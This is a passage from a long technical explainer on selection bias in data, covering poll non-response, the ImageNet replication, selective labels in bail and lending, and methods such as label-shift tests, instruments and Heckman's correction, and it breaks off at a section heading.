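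In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) compared the matched sample with the election results in each state. The root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was 13 percentage points for Trump's vote share and 5 points for Harris's. The sample had too few Trump voters in every state. Including respondents who did not vote could distort these figures, but the error for Trump was still 12 points among respondents later confirmed as voters.

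Chooi calculated these errors without the study's final weights, which use the actual election result, to see what the data would have shown before the election. They are therefore not the errors of the study's published estimates. Most pollsters would have weighted the sample in some other way before publishing a forecast.

Chooi calculates that the state samples, which ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, were only as accurate as random samples of 12 to 22. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were equivalent to about 19, and the 88 in Wyoming to about 17. But Chooi derives all these figures from one average correlation of about −0.0044, so they illustrate Meng's identity without testing it state by state. A better test is whether the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample, grew with the square root of the number of voters. For Trump's share, it did among all respondents and among likely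 voters, but not among confirmed voters.

Chooi also tried to correct the poll using only information available before the election. The correction takes the average correlation from the 2016 survey, uses Meng's identity to calculate the error that correlation would cause in 2024, and subtracts that error. This reduced the error for Trump from 13 points to 5. The result is encouraging, but Trump ran in both elections, and the correlation happened to be similar. Chooi warns that the correlation may differ in future elections.

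### The ImageNet replication

Selection can also distort test data. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, has long been a standard test for image classifiers. Its creators gathered candidate photographs for each label from the internet, asked paid workers to pick out the correct ones, and kept those that a convincing majority accepted.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated this process in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) to build a new test set of 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr. They measured each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted it for its label, and chose new images with the same distribution of selection frequencies as the original images. Yet models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

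Chance could not explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it would rarely move the accuracy by more than a percentage point. The models also didn't seem to have been tuned too closely to the old test set, because then the newest and best models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the others. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They built three test sets from the same pool to test how much the choice of images mattered.

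| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labeled photographs from the same source, so the selection rule alone changed accuracy by about 14 points. But the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly lower than the matched set's 0.73. If selection frequency measures difficulty, the matched images should have been about as easy as the originals.

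*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the gap to noise in the selection frequencies, each of which Recht and colleagues had estimated from about ten workers. Some hard images get a high selection frequency by luck. Such images are more common in an unfiltered pool from Flickr than in ImageNet, whose creators had already removed many hard images.

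Suppose 90% of workers would accept an easy image and 60% would accept a hard one. Suppose also that 80% of the original images are easy, but only 30% of those in the Flickr pool are. An easy image has a 19.4% chance of being accepted by exactly 8 of 10 workers, and a hard one has a 12.1% chance. By Bayes' rule, 86% of the original images with this score are easy, but only 41% of the Flickr images with the same score are. Matching on the score therefore pairs easy images with hard ones.

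To test this explanation, Engstrom and colleagues showed images from both sets to new workers, 40 for each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements, so the new images scored about 5 points lower, although they had earlier appeared to score 2 points higher. Recht and colleagues could not have seen this in their own averages, because they had used the same noisy scores to choose the images. After correcting for the noise, Engstrom and colleagues attributed about 8 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy to the way the images were selected, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained.

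That estimate depends on a statistical model of the noise, and the new workers were screened more strictly than the original ones. But the new workers saw both kinds of image mixed together and couldn't tell them apart, so the stricter screening is unlikely to have caused the gap between the two sets. Both sets are also selected, and nobody knows how accurate the models would be on an ideal population of photographs.

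This case differs from the loan archive because a photograph nearly determines its label, so selecting photographs by how recognizable they are is close to selecting on inputs. Matching the test sets on true selection frequency would probably have removed most of the gap, but Recht and colleagues had only a noisy estimate of that frequency. Even when selection is nearly ignorable, a correction can fail if it uses a poor measurement of the input that selection depends on.

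### Bail, credit and private information

In the United States, judges often decide whether to release defendants before trial. The court learns whether released defendants return for their hearings and whether they are arrested again, but nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released. These outcomes are therefore selective labels, like a bank's repayment records, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses bail as its example.

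The selection would be ignorable if judges relied only on what the dataset records, such as age, charge and criminal history. But a judge also sees the defendant in court and may learn whether he has a job or a supportive family. If this information helps predict reoffending, it makes the selection non-ignorable, as the unrecorded branch did in the loan archive.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants with identical records, half make a good impression in court, and 10% of these would reoffend. The other half make a bad impression, and 50% of these would reoffend. Judges release 80% of the first half and 20% of the second.

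| Impression in court | Defendants | Would reoffend | Released | Released and reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 500 | 50 | 400 | 40 |
| Bad | 500 | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 500 | 90 |

The reoffending rate is 18% among those released but 30% among all 1,000. The selection probability, here the chance of release, is 30% for people who would reoffend and 59% for people who would not, although their recorded inputs are the same. A model trained on the released defendants would predict 18% for everyone with this record, including people the judges had good reason to jail.

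Unlike the vaccination surveys, real bail and credit data have no official count to compare with. We can show how the error arises, but we can't measure it directly because nobody observes what jailed defendants or rejected applicants would have done. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes recent methods whose core problem is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

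*Beyond the Training Distribution* estimates a model's loss under both selective labels and covariate shift. For example, a hospital may want to know how well a diagnostic model will perform on its patients when the only test results come from another hospital, where doctors chose whom to test. The paper's method multiplies the loss on each labeled case by the usual covariate-shift weight and by the inverse of the probability that a patient with those inputs was tested. A second model predicts the loss from the inputs, which makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the weights. In experiments with eICU, a database of electronic health records, the estimates were closer to the model's true loss than those from methods that handle only one of the two problems.

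However, the method assumes that selection is ignorable, meaning it depends only on observed inputs. *Beyond the Training Distribution* states this assumption and notes that the observable data can't directly test it. In the bail example, all 500 released defendants have the same inputs and would get the same weight, so the estimated rate would still be 18%. The method suits cases where a written rule determines who gets a test, but not cases where doctors or judges act on things they see but don't record.

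### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Two related studies compare judges with a model using a method that works even if the judges have private information. The method relies on differences in how many defendants judges release. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, including in traits the dataset does not record. The assigned judge is then an instrument, meaning something that affects selection but not the outcome itself.

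*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls its method contraction. It starts with the defendants the most lenient judge released, all of whom have known outcomes. The model ranks them by risk, and we imagine jailing the riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's.

For example, suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 27 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 18 fail to return. We then let the model jail the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. Of the 70 who remain, 13 fail to return, which is 5 fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate. We know the outcomes of everyone the model chose between, because the lenient judge had released them all.

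The method's main limit is that it can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does, or that releases anyone whom that judge jailed. The ten defendants whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail in the comparison, so the model benefits from the judge's private information about them. The 13 failures therefore result from a lenient judge's decisions followed by a model's, and a model working alone might do worse. The comparison is also imprecise if the most lenient judge has handled few cases, and misleading if the court gives some judges more dangerous defendants than others.

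*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this kind of reasoning to bail decisions in New York City. In one simulation, following a model's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Jailing different people at the same rate requires releasing some defendants whom judges jailed, and nobody observed what those defendants would have done if released. These figures therefore need more assumptions than a comparison that only adds people to jail. The paper also points out that judges may care about things the model does not predict, such as violent crime or racial inequity, so a judge who disagrees with the model isn't necessarily making a mistake.

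### How a retrained model shapes its next dataset

Once a model makes the decisions, it determines which outcomes its developers see next. Suppose the court replaces its judges with a model that releases anyone whose predicted chance of reoffending is below 20%. The model learned a rate of 18% from the defendants the judges released, so it releases all 1,000 defendants in the example, and 300 of them reoffend. When the developers retrain it on these outcomes, it learns the true rate of 30% and starts to jail everyone with the same record.

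Retraining tends to correct overly optimistic predictions after they have done harm, but overly pessimistic ones can last indefinitely. Suppose 15% of one kind of defendant would reoffend if released, but the first dataset includes only a few of these defendants, and a quarter of those few reoffended. The model predicts 25%, and the court jails everyone of this kind. The court then collects no more outcomes for them, so retraining never corrects the estimate.

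Letting a model decide who is released also changes the type of selection. If the model uses only recorded inputs, selection is ignorable, because release no longer depends on anything outside the dataset. But some inputs now have a selection probability of zero, and reweighting cannot replace their missing outcomes. If judges can overrule the model, their private information affects the data again, and selection may be non-ignorable even among the inputs that still appear in the data.

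Similar loops can arise in medicine, where a model's risk score may influence which patients get the test that would confirm or refute it. *Beyond the Training Distribution* mentions this possibility for models that help doctors decide whom to test or treat.

Retraining could leave the estimates for both groups in the loan archive wrong. A lender that rejected anyone with a predicted default rate above 10% would lend to group A, predicted at 5.9%, and reject group B, predicted at 36%. Its next archive would contain no loans from B. If the lender went on losing A's records at the same rates, a model retrained on that archive would still predict 5.9% for A, even though the lender's accounts would show that a fifth of its loans had failed.

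## Can selection bias be detected, and from what data?

An analyst with only the selected dataset can detect selection if they know something about the shape of the population distribution. Comparing the dataset with inputs from the target population shows whether the input distribution differs, but not whether selection also depended on the outcome. Detecting that dependence usually requires outcomes that did not go through the same selection, or a variable that affected selection but not the outcome.

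### Clues in the shape of the data

We can't tell from the loan archive alone that anything is missing, because it amounts to four counts that a population with almost any pair of default rates could have produced. Selection can be easier to detect in continuous measurements. If exam scores usually follow a bell curve and a file of scores stops abruptly at 50, somebody probably removed the lower ones.

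Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2023), in *Identifying Selection Bias from Observational Data*, showed when such reasoning is sound. They assume linear selection, in which a case enters the dataset if a weighted sum of its recorded variables, which can include the outcome, exceeds a threshold. Sometimes random noise is added to the sum. Their first theorem covers selection without noise when the population belongs to a known exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the normal. No two members of such a family have the same shape over any region that contains some of the cases, so the part of the distribution that remains after selection determines the missing part. The second theorem allows noise but requires a normal population. The third replaces the known family with a symmetry, such as looking the same after a rotation about the center, and requires that selection remove less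 than half of the population.

Each idea has its own method. EXP fits the population and the selection boundary together by maximum likelihood. INV searches for a rotation that keeps the data as similar as possible to the original. If the rotation moves some points into an empty region, cases are probably missing from it. INV sets those points aside, improves the rotation without them, and repeats until nothing changes. It then draws the line that best separates the observed points from those that landed in empty regions.

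In simulations with three variables, EXP located the boundary slightly better than INV when the population was normal, but INV did clearly better when the population had heavier tails than EXP assumes. Both beat a version of kernel mean matching that had a second dataset for comparison. In simulations with ten variables, both were also better than the alternatives at identifying which variables selection depended on. This result is more useful here because selection is non-ignorable if it depends on the outcome.

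Kaltenpoth and Vreeken also removed the heaviest fifth of each species from a set of penguin measurements and looked for the boundary in traits such as bill and flipper length. INV's boundary was almost identical to that of a standard classifier given labels for which penguins were missing. In a catalog of planets outside the solar system, INV drew a boundary across an empty corner of the data where distant, dim stars should have been. Telescopes probably miss planets around such stars. This interpretation relies heavily on astronomical knowledge, since the empty corner is suspicious only if a star's brightness is unrelated to its distance from Earth.

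All the simulated datasets in these tests had undergone selection, so the tests measure how well the methods locate a boundary, but not how often they report one in unselected data. The methods can also miss selection that isn't linear. Suppose blood pressure in a population is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and a case d units from the mean enters the dataset with probability exp(−d²/200). Blood pressure in the dataset is then also exactly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the dataset looks like a complete sample from a less varied population.

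### Clues in the pattern of dependence

Causal discovery methods infer a causal graph from data, often by checking which variables are independent of each other. The FCI algorithm allows for selection and hidden common causes, but Zheng, Tang and colleagues point out in *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) that it leaves much about the selection ambiguous. They show that knowing the order of events can help resolve this ambiguity.

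Suppose a lender has 1,600 borrowers, half with high incomes and half with low ones. Half of each group later lose their jobs. In both groups, 60% of those who lose their jobs default, compared with 20% of those who keep them. The lender loses three quarters of the records of low-income borrowers who defaulted and keeps all the other records.

| Borrowers in the surviving records | Share of high-income borrowers who lost their jobs | Share of low-income borrowers who lost their jobs |
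|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 39% |
| Repaid | 33% | 33% |
| Defaulted | 75% | 75% |

In the surviving records, income and job loss are related, but the relation disappears when we separate borrowers by whether they defaulted. If default were only an effect of income and job loss, separating borrowers this way would normally create a relation rather than remove one. Default could explain the pattern if it had influenced income or job loss, but it happened after both, so selection is the remaining explanation.

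Zheng and colleagues prove that such tests can tell selection from direct causation, provided that the causal graph meets certain conditions. In the example, income must not affect job loss directly. They also assume faithfulness, meaning that independence in the data reflects the causal structure and not a numerical coincidence. Without that assumption, the records could be complete and come from a population that happened to have these proportions. Selection must also depend on at least two recorded variables. If the lender had lost three quarters of all defaulted records, regardless of income, income and job loss would be unrelated in the archive and the test would miss the selection, although the default rate would be badly wrong.

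Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, found that in linear models with normally distributed variables, selection can also leave traces in the ranks of submatrices of the covariance matrix. Experiments on selected people can also help detect selection. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a drug trial that enrolls only Alzheimer's patients. Blood glucose and hearing are unrelated in the population but related among the patients, because both contribute to the disease. When the treatment lowers glucose, hearing does not change, so glucose can't be affecting hearing. Because the two are still related among the patients, a standard algorithm would wrongly conclude that hearing affects glucose. The paper's algorithm allows for selection before the treatment began and can narrow the selection mechanism down to a set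 of graphs that can't be distinguished using the data.

Some methods recover causes from selected data without showing whether anyone selected it. Qiu, Montagna and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias*, study truncation, where a case always enters the dataset if it falls in some region and never does otherwise. Inside that region,

log P̃(x) = log P(x) − log P(S=1)

where x stands for all the recorded variables. The last term is a constant, so the slope of the log density is the same with and without selection. Their method works from such slopes, which is why truncation doesn't mislead it. For the same reason, those slopes can't reveal that truncation took place.

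### Comparing the inputs with the target population

Suppose the analyst of the loan archive also knows the group of each of the 2,000 borrowers. A random draw of 1,180 loans would contain about 590 from each group. The archive has 680 and 500, and the chance of an imbalance that large is less than one in a million. The analyst can be sure that the archive is not a random sample, but cannot tell from the group counts whether survival depended on the group alone. The test can also miss selection if each group loses the same share of its records.

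Even detecting that the distribution of inputs has changed is hard when the inputs are images or have many features. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared detection methods on two image collections. The best method ran a trained classifier on old and new images and tested whether the distribution of its predicted probabilities had changed. It detected 79% of the simulated shifts with 10,000 new images and 47% with 100. One of the shifts, removing some or all of the images of one class, was a form of selection on the outcome. The method detected this shift 40% of the time with 1,000 images and 70% of the time with 10,000, compared with 90% and 100% for moderate rotations and other distortions of the images.

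*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reran the benchmark and closely reproduced the original measurements. With 1,000 images, a kernel-based test detected the missing class 60% of the time for handwritten digits and 27% of the time for small color photographs. Simpler tests did worse.

A detected shift may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of the MNIST handwritten digits, although the split is supposed to be random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but this did not hurt the classifier.

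Newer detectors are designed to raise an alarm only when a model is likely to fail. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for models that are pretrained on millions of synthetic tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. The detector briefly retrains the last part of the model so that its predictions stay correct on known examples but differ from its original predictions on a new batch. If this is unusually easy, the new batch probably differs from the known examples.

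The detector was tested on two artificial shifts. One changed how common each class was, and the other swapped the labels without changing the inputs. The table gives results for four of the ten datasets. Each score is the chance that the detector ranks a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | No shift | Class proportions changed | Labels swapped | Accuracy lost when labels swapped |
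|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 64.9 points |
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98.2 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 82.7 points |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87.2 points |

On nine of the ten datasets, swapping the labels changed the score by no more than 0.03, even where the model became wrong about almost everything. Covertype was the exception only because Nguyen and colleagues' sampling also changed its inputs slightly. No detector that uses only the inputs could have done better because, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains, anything computed from the inputs keeps the same distribution if the distribution of the inputs doesn't change.

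The detector flagged changed class proportions in most datasets, but not in Bank Marketing, where the classes have similar inputs. Selection on the outcome is therefore easiest to detect from the inputs when the inputs predict the outcome well. In those cases, selection also changes P(y|x) least, and reweighting by inputs works best.

### A rival world with the same data

We can prove that we cannot tell from the loan archive and the list of borrowers whether selection depended on the outcome, because a second world would produce exactly the same data. In that world, the lender also made 1,000 loans to each group, but the true default rates are 5.9% and 36%, and whether a loan's record survives depends only on the group.

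| | Actual world, group A | Actual world, group B | Rival world, group A | Rival world, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True default rate | 20% | 60% | 5.9% | 36% |
| Survival of repaid records | 80% | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| Survival of defaulted records | 20% | 30% | 68% | 50% |
| Repaid loans in archive | 640 | 320 | 640 | 320 |
| Defaulted loans in archive | 40 | 180 | 40 | 180 |

Selection is non-ignorable in the actual world and ignorable in the rival one. A statistical test uses only the archive and the list, so it must behave the same way in both. If it wrongly reports non-ignorable selection 5% of the time in the rival world, it will detect the non-ignorable selection in the actual world only 5% of the time.

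Every case of non-ignorable selection has a rival like this. Keep the population's inputs as they are, give each input the outcome probabilities seen in the dataset, P̃(y|x), and let each input survive at its overall rate, P(S=1|x). The chance that a case in the rival world has input x and outcome y and enters the dataset is then

P(x) × P̃(y|x) × P(S=1|x) = P(x, y, S=1)

which is the same as in the original world. The distribution of inputs is also the same by construction. More data doesn't help, because the two worlds agree on the whole distribution and not just on one sample.

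*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves a more general theorem for tables with missing values, including tables where different rows lack different entries. For every fitted model in which a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself, exactly one model in which values are missing at random fits the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in what they predict for the missing values.

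If a table is missing only some of its outcomes, the counterpart fills in the missing outcomes in the same proportions as the observed ones. The archive and the list of borrowers together form such a table, with 320 missing outcomes in A and 500 in B. In A, 40 of the 680 observed loans defaulted, so the counterpart adds 320 × 40/680 ≈ 19 defaults, for a total of 59 in 1,000 (5.9%). In B it adds 180 defaults, for a total of 360 in 1,000, so the default rates in both groups are the same as in the rival world.

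Molenberghs and colleagues applied the theorem to a survey that the Slovenian government ran a month before the plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. Many people answered "don't know" when asked whether they favored independence or would attend the plebiscite. Several models with different non-ignorable mechanisms reproduced the observed answers exactly but filled in the missing ones very differently. They all had the same missing-at-random counterpart, which estimated that 89.2% of people would turn out and vote yes. The actual figure was 88.5%, while an earlier non-ignorable model estimated 78.2%. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for making a missing-at-random model the main analysis. That seems right for this survey, but only the plebiscite result showed this, and weighting by recorded inputs failed badly in the vaccination surveys.

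The theorem also limits what a significance test within a single model can prove. In Heckman's model, for example, a correlation between the two error terms indicates non-ignorable selection only if the model's equations and distributions are correct. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken's methods can likewise show that the data favor selection over no selection within a family of models, but not that the family is the right one. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* states that nobody can prove its assumptions about selection from partly observed data, and offers approximate checks instead, such as comparing the distributions of estimated selection probabilities in selected and target cases.

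### What label shift predicts

Unlabeled inputs can refute label shift but not covariate shift. If only the proportions of the outcomes have changed, the inputs in the target population must be a mixture of the inputs seen with each outcome in the dataset. In the loan archive, A accounts for 18.2% of defaulted loans and 66.7% of repaid ones, so under label shift A's share of the population must lie between those figures. The actual share is 50%, which fits a default rate of 34.4%. Label shift therefore passes this test, even though it is false and the true default rate is 40%.

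The test becomes stricter with more kinds of input. Suppose the lender also made 1,000 loans to a group C, 400 of which defaulted, and kept the records of 80% of the repaid loans and 20% of the defaulted ones. The archive would then have the following shares.

| Group | Share of defaulted loans in archive | Share of repaid loans in archive | Share of population | Overall default rate that would fit |
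|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.3% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 36% |
| B | 60.0% | 22.2% | 33.3% | 29% |
| C | 26.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

No single default rate fits all three groups, so the analyst can reject label shift without seeing any new outcomes. With a real sample, the analyst would need a significance test to allow for chance.

Covariate shift is compatible with any mix of inputs in the target population, provided that the dataset contains every kind of input that occurs there. So if an analyst rejects label shift and assumes covariate shift instead, these data could not have contradicted the new assumption.

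### Looking up some of the missing outcomes

A few outcomes from the target population can show whether selection bias is present, which inputs alone cannot do, however many there are. Suppose the lender's accounts still show who repaid, and someone looks up 50 of A's original 1,000 loans at random. About 10 will have defaulted. If the archive's default rate of 5.9% were correct, the chance of seeing 10 or more defaults would be less than one in a thousand.

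Looking up lost records is more efficient still. If selection were ignorable, the loans missing from the archive would default at the same rate as those in it. But 160 of A's 320 lost loans defaulted, or 50%, as did 420 of B's 500, or 84%. Ten lost loans from A would contain about five defaults, which would happen by chance only about once in 7,000 tries if the true rate were 5.9%. The ten loans must be a random sample of the lost ones. If repaid loans were easier to trace, the check would also suffer from selection bias.

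This comparison is simple because the archive has only two kinds of input. With many inputs, few cases share the same values, and standard tests compare whole distributions instead of P(y|x). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests testing for label shift first and, if there is none, then testing the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. But a change in the joint distribution could come from the inputs alone. The paper also suggests comparing the inputs within each outcome. This would be informative for the loan archive, because A's share of repaid loans matches the population's but its share of defaulted loans does not. The lender must have lost defaulted records at different rates in the two groups.

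*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor a deployed model when labels are expensive. A second model guesses the labels of many new cases, and the method uses a small number of real labels to correct for that model's errors. It raises an alarm when the deployed model's average loss has risen by more than a set tolerance, whatever the cause, and it limits the rate of false alarms without assumptions about the data.

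### Splitting a drop in performance

Once some target outcomes are available, an analyst can ask how much of a model's extra error comes from different inputs and how much from different outcomes for the same inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this with a shared distribution of inputs, made up only of inputs that occur in both the training and the target data. They move from the training distribution to the target distribution in three steps and record how much the loss changes at each one:

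1. Change the inputs from the training mix to the shared mix, and keep the training outcomes.
2. Keep the shared mix, and change the outcomes given each input from training to target.
3. Keep the target outcomes, and change the inputs from the shared mix to the target mix.

The model that predicts repayment for everybody has an error rate 21.4 percentage points higher in the population than in the archive. With a shared mix of 54% A and 46% B, which is between the archive's mix and the population's, the first step raises the error by 1.1 points, the second by 18.7 and the third by 1.6. Most of the gap therefore comes from the changed default rates within groups. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses the same decomposition to study the kind of model that Nguyen and colleagues monitor.

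The split depends on which inputs the dataset records. In the earlier example of careful and careless branches, if the archive also listed the branch, selection would be ignorable, the second step would add nothing, and the same 21.4 points would count entirely as a change in inputs. A large second step can therefore mean that the dataset lacks an important input.

A change in P(y|x) also doesn't prove that selection caused it. The archive might be a complete record of better years, before a recession raised A's default rate from 5.9% to 20% and B's from 36% to 60%. Or it might be complete and current, but kept by a clerk who recorded 71% of A's defaults and 40% of B's as repaid. By Hein's result, some selection process could account for any difference between two distributions whose ratio is bounded, so selection is nearly always a possible explanation. Confirming it requires comparing selected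 and unselected cases from the same population and period, with outcomes measured in the same way. Looking up the lost loans would allow this comparison, but sampling next year's borrowers would not.

### A variable that affects selection but not the outcome

Even when nobody can look up the missing outcomes, the dataset sometimes records something that influenced selection but could not have influenced the outcome. Suppose the lender sent each file at random to one of two storage sites, one damper than the other, and the site had no effect on whether borrowers repaid. If survival depended only on the group and the site, the surviving files from both sites would show the same default rate within each group, even if one site lost far more files. Different default rates would mean that survival also depended on the outcome, or on something related to it.

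The table shows how this could work for group A, where each site receives 400 repaid loans and 100 defaults. Together, the two sites keep 80% of repaid records and 20% of defaults, the same rates as in the original archive.

| | Dry site | Damp site |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of repaid records | 90% | 70% |
| Survival of defaulted records | 35% | 5% |
| Repaid loans in archive | 360 | 280 |
| Defaulted loans in archive | 35 | 5 |
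| Default rate in archive | 8.9% | 1.8% |

If selection were ignorable, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 tries. The rival explanation is still possible, but it now requires borrowers to default five times as often when their files go to the dry site. We reject it because we know how the lender assigned the files, which we could not have learned from the data.

The test is therefore valid only if the variable is linked to the outcome solely through the recorded inputs. The careful and careless branches would fail this requirement, because careful branches also vetted their borrowers. Their loans would default less often even in a complete archive, so someone who used the branch in this test would mistake good lending for selection. A difference between the sites shows only that selection is non-ignorable or that the site is related to repayment in some other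 way.

Equal default rates at the two sites are weaker evidence. Suppose the dry site had kept 96% of repaid records and 24% of defaults, and the damp site 64% and 16%. The archive would hold 384 repaid loans and 24 defaults from the dry site, and 256 and 16 from the damp one. Both sites would show a default rate of 5.9%, although the true rate is 20%. By the odds identity, the test works only if the survival probability of repaid records divided by that of defaulted records differs between sites, and here that ratio is 4 at both.

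Random assignment of cases to judges allows a similar test. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants with identical records, 18% of the people whom the judges released reoffended. If a stricter judge released 80% of those who made a good impression and none of the others, only 10% of the people released would reoffend. If all the judges had relied only on the records, their released defendants would have reoffended at the same rate, so the difference shows that at least one judge used information the dataset lacks. This assumes that judges affect reoffending only by deciding who is released. If one judge also ordered closer supervision, the rates could differ even if every judge relied only on the records. With further assumptions, variables like judge assignment can also help correct the bias.

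## Which extra assumptions make a correction possible?

The loan archive is compatible with almost any pair of default rates. To correct it, we need an extra assumption about how the lender lost records or what the population looks like, and usually more data. Three kinds of method rely on one extra variable, which has to meet a different condition in each.

| Extra variable | Example | Condition it must meet |
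|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Storage site of the file | Affects survival but is unrelated to repayment within each group |
| Shadow variable | Warning flag from a credit bureau | Is related to repayment, but unrelated to survival among loans with the same group and outcome |
| Privileged information | Branch that made the loan | Explains the link between survival and repayment, so that the two are unrelated among loans with the same group and branch |

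Other methods assume that we know the selection rule or the shape of the population distribution.

### Heckman's two equations

Heckman's 1979 correction is for continuous outcomes such as wages. It uses one equation for the outcome and one for selection:

y = xβ + ε

S = 1 if wγ + u > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here w stands for the variables that affect selection, and β and γ are coefficients. Heckman's model assumes that the error terms ε and u are jointly normal, with standard deviations σ and 1 and correlation ρ (unrelated to Meng's data defect correlation). If ρ is positive, women are more likely to work when they could earn more than their recorded features predict.

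Because the errors are jointly normal, we can write ε as ρσu plus a remainder that is independent of u. Selection acts only on u, so the remainder still averages zero among the selected cases, and the average of ε is ρσ times the average of u. Let c = wγ. A case enters the dataset if u is above −c, and the average of a standard normal variable above −c is

E[u | u > −c] = φ(c)/Φ(c) = λ(c)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(c) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below c, which is also the chance of selection. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. The average outcome among selected cases is therefore

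E[y | x, w, S=1] = xβ + ρσλ(wγ)

For someone with a 50% chance of selection, c is 0 and λ is 0.399/0.5, or 0.80. If ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the added term is 0.40, so selected outcomes are on average 0.40 standard deviations too high. The term rises to 0.88 when the chance of selection is 10% and falls to 0.10 when it is 90%.

*On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) describes the two steps of the correction in detail. The first step fits a probit regression to both selected and unselected cases to estimate γ, which is then used to compute λ for each selected case. The second step fits an ordinary regression of the outcome on x and λ, using only the selected cases. The coefficient of λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients estimate β without the selection bias.

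The model allows selection to depend on the outcome, but only in one particular way. Its assumptions imply that

P(S=1 | x, w, y) = Φ( [wγ + ρ(y − xβ)/σ] / √(1 − ρ²) )

With ρ = 0.5 and wγ = 0, a woman whose potential wage is one standard deviation above what her features predict has a 72% chance of working, and a woman one standard deviation below has a 28% chance. This formula could not describe selection in which people with unusually high and unusually low wages were both less likely to appear in the data.

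According to *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026), the method requires a correct selection equation, jointly normal errors with constant variance and correlation, and data on the variables in w for people who did not enter the dataset. Genetic studies often fit the selection equation once and reuse it for every genetic variant, which also assumes that no single variant has much effect on who takes part. The loan archive doesn't meet the requirement for data on w, because no record of the lost loans exists.

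### A variable that affects selection only

Heckman's method works best when w includes an instrument. Suppose a lottery gives some mothers free childcare. Among women with the same recorded features, 90% of the winners work and 50% of the losers do. Employers would offer both groups an average of $20 an hour, with a standard deviation of $6, and ρ is 0.5.

| | Chance of working | λ | Average wage of those who work |
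|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 90% | 0.195 | $20.58 |
| Lottery losers | 50% | 0.798 | $22.39 |

The lottery can't have changed what employers offer, so the difference of $1.81 must come from selection. Dividing $1.81 by 0.603, the difference in λ, gives ρσ = 3. The winners' average is too high by 3 × 0.195, or $0.58, and subtracting this gives the true average of $20.

Without an instrument, λ depends only on variables already in the outcome equation. The regression can still separate λ from xβ in principle, because only λ is curved. But λ is nearly straight over most of its range. As the chance of selection rises from 16% to 84%, λ falls from 1.53 to 0.29 and stays within 0.06 of a straight line. In practice, the regression can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of x. A slight curve in the true relationship between features and wages would look like selection bias,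 and the method would wrongly correct for it.

An instrument alone is not enough either. In the earlier example of storage sites, each site received 500 of group A's loans. The five unknowns are the default rate and the survival probabilities of repaid and defaulted records at each of the two sites, but the archive gives only four counts. If one site had kept every file, its default rate would be the true one. Otherwise we need a formula for how the rate would change as survival approached 100%, and Heckman's assumption of normal errors provides one for wages. Random assignment to lenient and strict judges is also an instrument and has the same limitation.

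### BiasCorr and later work

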